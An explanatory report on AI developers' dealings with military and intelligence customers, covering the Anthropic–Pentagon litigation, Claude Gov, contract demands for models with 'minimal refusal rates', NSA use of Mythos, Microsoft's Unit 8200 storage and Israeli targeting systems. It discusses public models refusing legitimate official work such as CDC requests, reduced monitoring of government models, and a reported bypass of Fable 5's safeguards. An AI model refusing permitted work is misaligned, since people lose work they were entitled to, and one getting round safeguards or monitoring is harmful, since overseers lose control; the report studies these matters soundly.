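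Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic before the September ruling. They included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon. The imbalance shows how worried the technology industry and many former officials were, but the briefs evidently did not persuade the majority of the judges.

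### What the next company can expect

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252, because that law is narrower than the one it was applying. The two rulings conflict more on motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon was reacting to a rejected contract term.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and anger at the company each explain part of the government's response. OpenAI publicly criticised the designation and kept its contract, which suggests that accepting the terms mattered more than staying quiet. Michael was also still trying to reach a deal with Anthropic after Amodei's public statement. But a rejected contract term does not explain why the Treasury had to drop Claude, or why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Anger at the company explains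 those measures better.

Lin's ruling gives some protection to a company that argues publicly for limits. The government can stop buying from the company but cannot punish it for making the argument. Because the ruling protects speech, a company that declines quietly may have a weaker case than one that publishes its reasons.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling is more useful to the government. If it stands, the Pentagon can exclude a company because its model might not do everything the military asks and, in an urgent case, hear the company's objections afterward. Officials therefore have reason to use § 4713 rather than § 3252 next time. They also have reason to avoid angry posts, which gave Lin much of her evidence. A quieter exclusion would be harder to challenge and almost as damaging to the company.

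### Discouraging other customers

Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic went well beyond either statute, and the government later conceded that no law authorised it. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order it. She declined, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the order without mentioning it, by giving the next contract to someone else.

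Lin suspended the order less than four weeks after it took effect. In that time, several law firms warned clients that they might need to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about products that already contained Claude's work.

The Supreme Court has limited this sort of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that a New York official could not punish the NRA's speech by coercing insurers into dropping the group. Lin cited that case in rejecting the government's claim that it had targeted only Anthropic's business conduct. But lawsuits take time, and nervous customers can leave before a court rules.

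Even a lawful exclusion can frighten customers who have no legal duty to leave. The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers Claude only in work for the Pentagon. Lawyers at Blank Rome afterward suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require that, but doing so may be cheaper than proving that no employee used Claude on a military project. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

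### Compelling supply

Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act at his meeting with Amodei on 24 February but never used it. The act, passed in 1950 early in the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. Wilfully disobeying can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for Anthropic, but the threat of prison might concern its executives.

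The Defense Production Act works best when the government wants more of something a company already makes, or could make with its existing factories. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to produce ventilators for Covid-19 patients. Using it against Anthropic would have raised harder questions, and the answers depend on what the Pentagon demanded.

The government's simplest demand would have been for the same Claude Gov without the two contractual limits. The regulations for these priority orders normally let a supplier reject one if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the phrase is about prices and delivery, or the Commerce Department could have overridden the exception. No court has decided whether a limit on how a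 customer uses an AI model is such a term.

A demand for a retrained model that refused fewer requests would have gone further. Suppliers can normally turn down orders for things they do not supply, and Anthropic could have said that it did not make such a model. It might also have objected on free speech grounds to being told which values to train into Claude. Even if the government had won, it would have depended on engineers who did not want to do the work, and it could not easily have told a half-hearted effort from an honest failure.

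The Pentagon had less need to compel Anthropic than its threat suggested. It already had a working copy of Claude, and once OpenAI agreed to supply classified systems, it could get newer models more easily from OpenAI than by fighting Anthropic in court.

The threat helped Anthropic in court, because Lin agreed with Amodei that it contradicted the claim that the company was a danger.

### Who should set the limits

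The administration's basic argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that writes the laws governing them, but they did not elect Dario Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product may support, it holds some military power without answering to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology, because commanders then cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

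This argument applies whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits. Another company might forbid the use of its model to defend an ally because its chief executive dislikes the ally's government. People who were glad that Anthropic restrained the Pentagon would probably be less happy about that limit.

Anthropic's defenders reply that setting terms is different from having a veto. A printing company that turns down a government pamphlet does not stop the government from publishing it. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The defenders also think a model's makers know things about it that its users do not. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

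The administration's side can answer that Anthropic's terms determined what the Pentagon could do until it had a replacement ready. The appeal to technical knowledge also covers only part of the dispute. Anthropic would still object even if Claude were perfectly reliable at piecing together Americans' movements from purchased records. The company gave the court a moral reason for keeping its limits, saying that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values".

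The disagreement is sharpest over surveillance, where Amodei thinks the law has not kept up with the technology. The argument from democracy is that Congress should change the law, and that a company should not fill the gap with its own preferences. But Congress can take years. In the meantime the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret, and voters cannot easily punish a president for a programme they don't know about.

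Anyone who appeals to democracy must also count the limits that elected legislators put on the executive. Congress let the Pentagon exclude suppliers under certain conditions, but it gave no one the power to order the boycott that Hegseth announced. A court that stops an official from exceeding such a law is protecting a democratic decision. If the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law survives, Congress can narrow the law or give the Pentagon a clear power to insist on all lawful uses.

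Much of the disagreement depends on how easily the government can replace the company. If it can switch within weeks, a supplier's limits are hardly a veto, and the government has little reason to do more than take the contract elsewhere. If switching takes a year, the government has a fair complaint, but banning the supplier immediately would hurt the armed forces too. A contract could deal with most of this by stating the limits at the start and requiring the company to keep supplying the existing model for a fixed period after either side ends the agreement. The Pentagon got something close to that in practice, because it kept using Claude for months after declaring it a risk.

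## Government versions of commercial models

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic while the two were negotiating changes to a July 2025 contract. Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed similar contracts that month, and each of the four contracts was worth up to $200 million. All four companies already ran public chatbots. The Pentagon was paying them to adapt their models to its work, and an adapted model may do things for a soldier or an intelligence officer that the public version refuses to do for anyone.

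### What the Pentagon ordered

The companies said little about the contracts at the time. More came out in September 2026, when Biddle examined over 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting".

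Much of the work was an exchange of knowledge. The Pentagon could give the developers test data from military tasks and brief them on its operations and the threats it faced. In return, the companies would explain how their newest models performed, what they expected from the next ones, and what they thought of the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google would also brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. The Pentagon hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

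That last phrase is in all four contracts, including Anthropic's. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the papers cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they set. But an autonomous system isn't necessarily a weapon, and Amodei had openly offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable, so Anthropic was evidently willing to work quite close to its own limit.

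The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts focus too much on dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, who are usually the first to see what a new model can do, and equally good reason to get a second opinion.

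The papers become less informative as the contracts grow, because the government blacked out its descriptions of the work it added later. An OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026, the day the company agreed to supply classified networks, lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside military commands, including those in a war zone. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section. Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

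Military staff get these models mainly through GenAI.mil, for unclassified work, and through classified networks, which have their own suppliers. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists the suppliers that had signed up for classified networks by May 2026: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use". The Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) adds that one company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

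### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

A company can make a government version without training a model from scratch. Late in training, developers typically give a model many sample requests and reward the answers they prefer. They might reward the public version for refusing to help choose targets for an air strike, but they can penalize a government version for the same refusal.

Claude Gov is the best-documented example because Anthropic had to describe it in court. The table compares it with the public Claude, based mainly on findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

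| | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Anthropic trains the model on its published constitution | The model refuses less with classified material, and the constitution may not fully apply |
| Monitoring | Anthropic's systems can spot harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it | A monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general policy | A looser policy that allows offensive cyber operations, for example, but keeps the two limits that led to the break |
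| Hosting | Ordinary commercial servers | Systems approved for government work, including top-secret ones |

The change that Anthropic advertised most openly, improved handling of classified materials, sounds harmless. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company writes that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Caution makes sense in a public model, because a user who pastes in a document marked secret may have no right to it, but an intelligence analyst handles such documents all day. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Anthropic built the models specially for these customers and used their feedback.

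Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. This is only partly reassuring, because the same test can be scored by different standards. Testers may count a refusal as a success for the public model but a failure for the government one.

Hosting probably matters more than any of this, because it determines what the company can find out. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5, a public model it launched in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It has no such records for Claude Gov, so it could not investigate dangerous answers on a classified network unless the Pentagon reported them.

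Claude Gov was for civilian government as well as the armed forces. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, to offer it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would expand access to Claude for its staff of more than 10,000. Anthropic expected this to help research in areas including nuclear deterrence.

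### The constitution and its exception

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (lead authors Askell and Carlsmith), a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and it uses the document in training. *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's "mainline, general-access" models and states that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution".

Anthropic has said that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution" as Claude. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Abiri (2026) treats this as an extraordinary admission. Abiri points to a passage in the constitution that tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The model that soldiers use may therefore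 lack this disposition. Abiri concludes that the real limits on the Pentagon were in the contract.

That goes a little further than Anthropic's words, since "not fully" and "not necessarily" leave room for a great deal of overlap. Claude Gov may well refuse to help with a coup. The known refusals to government users don't settle the matter, because the clearest case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), involved the ordinary commercial model. On the evidence available, Abiri is probably right that the contract was the main constraint.

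### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an amended version of the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The contract defines these as models "that are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

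Whether OpenAI ever agreed to this is disputed. Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI accepted version P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked the government for final contracts only, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether this was the final text, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version.

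Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Emil Michael's office at the Pentagon, then suggested the document might be a draft, though he was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the right one would follow, but could not say when.

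OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it", he said. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

This could easily be true, since officials do release the wrong draft and a lawyer could have confirmed it without checking carefully. The final version of P00003 would settle the matter, but neither side gave it to The Intercept. Both denials are also about the phrase "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI could have struck out while still supplying a model that seldom refuses. The 27 February contract has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

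Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such a model. The request fits Hegseth's January demand for models without usage limits. Removing a restriction from the contract does little if the model has been trained to refuse, so the Pentagon had reason to ask for changes to the training too.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The definition is too vague to be sure, because it includes no number or criteria for which requests count. A model that refused one in a thousand ordinary military requests could still refuse every request for help with a nerve agent, or it could have had nearly all its safeguards removed. A contract that listed the requests the model should still refuse would have been much more informative.

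### Mythos: too dangerous for the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept the whole model from the public. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic judged the general-purpose model so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Knowing about a flaw can help a company repair its software or help someone else break into it.

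Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing and presented it as a way to help defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports roughly 50 initial partners, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports about 40, only 12 of which Anthropic had named. One source told Axios that the NSA was among the unnamed partners.

Axios reported on 19 April, 12 days after the announcement, that the NSA was using Mythos. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The district court found that Anthropic had briefed senior government officials before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and cited news reports that NASA was beginning to deploy it. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through Britain's AI Security Institute.

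Most organisations with Mythos were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but the NSA may have planned to use it to attack other people's. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, says the newspaper's two sources thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the model. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* explains the arrangement on the grounds that America's adversaries will surely be using such tools too.

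All this comes from anonymous sources. If it is right, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it could be used in attacks, while its own staff helped the NSA use it for attacks. The company broke no promise, since its policy for government customers already allowed offensive cyber operations. But someone who had read only about Project Glasswing would be unlikely to guess this. The two activities also conflict to some extent, because the NSA can no longer use a flaw once a Glasswing partner repairs it.

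Anthropic had declined to release the model generally but supplied it to the government within days, so the government did not need another supplier in this case.

### First in the queue

On 2 June 2026 President Trump made early government access a matter of policy, in an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, he had pulled an earlier version over worries that it would make American companies less competitive. The text that he signed, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following arrangements:

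- Officials develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models.
- The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The order is also strongly defensive in part, with plans to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Still, a developer that takes part may give the government a dangerous model a month before any hospital or bank has it. The agency that judges how dangerous the model is would also be one of its most eager users. The order allows for conditions on how the government uses a model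 during that month, but does not limit that use to testing.

Ten days later the government stopped asking and issued the export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both successors to Mythos Preview, offline. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders, while Mythos 5 was for vetted partners. The directive barred only foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from using the models, but the company could comply only by shutting out everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the method uncover only minor, known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

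The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 came back the next day under an agreement with the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, so the NSA could presumably have kept using it while the public waited for Fable.

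### How long the lead lasted

In early June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but at least one rival seems to have built one sooner. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The request came within 12 weeks of the Mythos announcement. Officials evidently thought GPT-5.6 needed similar handling, though the request does not prove that it was as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

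Klare wrote for the Arms Control Association in September that experts thought other companies, including some in China, already offered similar abilities or soon would. Klare quoted Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, who warned that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope".

Anthropic was also widening access itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes it much harder to misuse.

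The restriction seems to have given defenders a few extra months. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, though flaws take longer to repair than to find. Any intelligence agency with access had the same few months to look for unrepaired flaws.

### Why a state might need different answers

The Intercept notes that the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. That is surely the right answer for a member of the public, but it makes the product useless to an air force officer whose lawful job is to rank targets. An officer translating an intercepted conversation about a bomb plot, or a scientist designing protection against chemical weapons, would run into similar refusals. The CDC, a public health agency, did run into them, and nobody seems to have thought it was wrong to ask.

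A company has to make its public product cautious because it cannot tell who is asking. Suppose a million members of the public ask a dangerous question and one in 10,000 of them means harm. Answering would help 100 people who mean harm. If 5,000 officials with security clearances asked the same question, and the same proportion meant harm, answering would help an expected 0.5 such people. Vetting should lower that number further. The company can therefore defend giving the officials an answer that it withholds from the public.

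Vetting works well against a rogue individual, but it doesn't protect against an institution that gives a bad order, because the official who carries out the order is doing the job the state vetted them for. The constitution's example of a soldier ordered to fire on protesters illustrates this danger, which is greatest with the customers for whom companies loosen the model's refusals.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that the state should control the limits on military AI. In its proposed design, commercial models only supply analysis. Military-owned software controls which outputs the military may use, records what happened and requires a person to approve serious actions. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests. But its proposal would move the limits rather than abolish them, which makes it a better case for a compliant model than a general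 dislike of refusals. Khlaaf, who distrusts models with few safeguards, also objects to private companies making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the state has replaced the limits it removes. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, found in March 2026 that Congress and the public often cannot see whether military AI systems follow the laws of war and other safeguards. It also reported that the Pentagon had sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 calls for rigorous testing of AI systems, but the Pentagon would also have to rebuild the staff who do it.

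Companies could help by stating which of their public commitments also apply to their government models. This need not reveal anything about operations. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a few limits, but much of the detail became public only because Anthropic sued the government over its designation and The Intercept sued for the contracts. Without those lawsuits, the public might not know that Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, or that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses.

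## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, which does roughly the same work as the American NSA. Journalists had reported that the unit was keeping intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could end the service whenever it chose because the unit's files sat in its own data centres, though finding out what they contained was much harder. Anthropic, by contrast, could not reach Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

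### A million calls an hour

The fullest account of the project is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. +972 investigated the project with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, and the Guardian published its report on 6 August 2025.

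The idea came from Yossi Sariel, who was an intelligence officer in 2015 during a wave of stabbings, many of them by Palestinian teenagers unknown to the security services. Watching known suspects could not prevent such attacks. An officer who served under Sariel described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". But Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021, after taking command of the unit, Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit could then store the calls of millions of people.

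Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". The West Bank and Gaza have a little over five million inhabitants, so that would be four or five calls a day per person, which is probably nearly every call they made.

By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Some of it may have belonged to units other than Unit 8200, since dozens of them bought Azure services. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the surveillance programme's data at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 140 million hours at the same rate.

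Three intelligence sources told +972 that the army had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza and often relied on them for arrests in the West Bank. An Associated Press investigation found that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could check against its own targeting systems. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army had no good reason to arrest someone, it looked for one in the recordings.

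### Two reviews

Microsoft had already looked for misuse once. In May 2025, after employee protests, it announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The company said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, but that does not explain how it missed 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers.

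*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) suggests that the first review failed partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some of the engineers who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it and appear to have understood what the storage was for.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The lawyers did not open the files either, because Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. They worked from Microsoft's own accounts, documents and emails. They found evidence for "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, but that evidence did not establish that the files were phone calls. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian for reporting that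 drew on sources with information the company could not access.

Microsoft says it never knew that Unit 8200 was using its services to surveil civilians, and that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military first replied that its agreements with companies are legally supervised and that it follows international law. It later told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to believe, because Microsoft itself had said it sold cloud services and AI translation to the defence ministry.

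### What Microsoft withdrew and what it kept selling

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit or list the services. Microsoft was enforcing its existing standard terms, which prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with those terms, but did not announce any reversal of the decision.

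Most of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, states that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation, and still helps protect Israel from cyber-attacks. Other Israeli units could therefore keep buying the kinds of service that Unit 8200 had lost. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit".

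### Where the recordings went

The recordings had probably left the Netherlands by the time Microsoft acted. Ynetnews reports that the unit moved them hastily after the August article, and that sources thought they might be going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

The unit had seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's announcement. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would take a steady connection of about 106 gigabits per second, which large data centres can provide. Replacing the AI services may have taken longer, because engineers would have had to adapt the unit's software to another company's tools. Nobody has reported how long that took or whether any intelligence work stopped in the meantime.

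Microsoft's investigation widened in 2026. A team from abroad visited Microsoft Israel to find out whether other military units had broken the terms of service, and whether local managers had been open with headquarters. Alon Haimovich, who ran the Israeli business, left in May along with several other managers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft France temporarily took charge of the business, though company sources denied this to Ynetnews.

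Globes also reported estimates that the defence ministry's computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry was expected to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale.

In June Microsoft promised more thorough reviews before it signs national security contracts, and it has opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances in some countries. That could matter more than the other changes, because the law may bar an employee with a clearance from telling headquarters what a customer is doing.

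On 7 December 2026, two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, complained about Microsoft to the Dutch data protection authority, using documents from a company whistleblower. According to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), the documents link data in a Microsoft data centre at Middenmeer to an Israeli government phone app that Palestinians use. If the groups are right, Microsoft kept processing Palestinians' data in the Netherlands for Israel after the phone recordings had gone. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $11 billion based on Microsoft's revenue for its 2025 financial year.

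### The unit's own language model

Unit 8200 also builds AI itself. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was training a large language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The Jerusalem Post added that the model was learning spoken Palestinian and Lebanese Arabic, and that the unit wanted a chatbot to answer questions about the people the unit monitors.

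Commercial models learn mostly from written text, and everyday spoken Arabic differs a good deal from the written language, so the unit had a practical reason to train its own model. It also had recordings that no company could lawfully collect. According to the Guardian, reservists with experience at large technology companies helped. A model specialised in a few dialects also needs far less computing power than a frontier model.

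No one has published an error rate for the model. Language models sometimes invent answers, so an officer who asks one whether a man has ever talked about an attack would have to check its answer against the recordings.

### Lavender and the other targeting systems

Israel was already using target-recommendation systems in the first weeks of the Gaza war in 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) describes the system that marks people as targets, based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had developed it. Palantir has said that the Israeli systems are independent of its technology and predate its 2024 partnership with the defence ministry, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

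Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. It used surveillance data such as people's movements and social connections. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that relatives' past arrests and intercepted calls could also count. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Fortune (2024) notes that the training data included some civil defence workers, which may have taught the system to mistake rescue workers, and people who behave like them, for militants.

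The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. This presumably means 10% of the people it marked, because a 10% error rate across Gaza's roughly two million inhabitants would have produced a far longer list. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The army could also lengthen the list by lowering the threshold, which would normally add more mistakes.

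Officers often spent about "20 seconds" reviewing each target, mainly to check that the person was male, according to one source in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024). That is less than half the 45 seconds that an American officer estimated for Maven. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking that targets were male would catch some of the system's mistakes, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male rescue worker.

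The Decoder reports that two other systems worked alongside Lavender. The Gospel recommended buildings to strike. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted officers when those people went home. The army often bombed them there at night, with their families. The strike could come some time after the alert, so some bombs hit a home after the target had left.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says these systems help analysts and do not replace human decisions. At the time, it described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims because the officers were all anonymous.

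The two sides disagree most about how people used the system. The army's rules may well have required an analyst to examine every target independently, but officers under pressure in the first weeks of the war may still have approved names after a glance. Records of how long each approval took could show which account is more accurate, but the army has not published any.

### What did the withdrawal change?

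Unit 8200 lost Microsoft's storage and processing for the recordings, but it kept the recordings, the means to intercept more, and the people who knew how to use them. Microsoft engineers had also supported Israeli intelligence units during the war. IHRB cites the Guardian's estimate of 19,000 hours of support, worth $10 million. That is only nine or ten person-years of work, and Israel has a large technology industry whose staff often serve in the reserves.

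The effect on cost is less clear. One source told +972 that renting space from Microsoft cost considerably more than buying servers would have, so leaving Azure might save the army money in the long run. Other sources said that the collection was too large for military servers alone. Both could be right if the army could afford the servers but lacked the space to house them or the staff to run them, in which case it would still need a cloud company.

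The two obvious candidates to take over the work were Amazon and Google, which share the Israeli government's Nimbus contract. They agreed to build data centres in Israel so that foreign regulators could not easily reach the data. Globes reports that people in the industry believe the companies' contracts also make it hard for them to cut off the government or the army. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services. Moving data to Israel reduces that risk, but it also deprives Palestinians of a possible route to a European court. The work seems to have gone to suppliers less likely to withdraw, as with Palantir's growing role after Google left Maven.

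There is a stronger case that Microsoft's decision mattered as a precedent. IHRB thinks Microsoft was perhaps the first major American technology company to withdraw any product from the Israeli army since the Gaza war began. The decision also gave campaigners an example to cite to other suppliers. But when the digital rights group EFF again asked Google and Amazon about their human rights promises, neither gave a substantive answer.

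The public learned of the surveillance from journalists and their sources before Microsoft withdrew any services. Microsoft then confirmed part of the story, which made it much harder for the Israeli military to dismiss. The confirmation also made other Israeli units' use of Azure a matter for investigation.

Microsoft's restraint was only partly voluntary. According to Ynetnews, the company's worry was commercial as well as ideological, because hosting such data in Europe exposed it to lawsuits and fines. Microsoft had expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, but a large European fine could have cost it many times that. The Israeli government also had much less power over Microsoft than the Pentagon had over Anthropic. Israel's defence ministry appears to have moved much of its cloud work elsewhere while keeping its Windows and Office licences.

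## The American autonomous weapons programme and its rules

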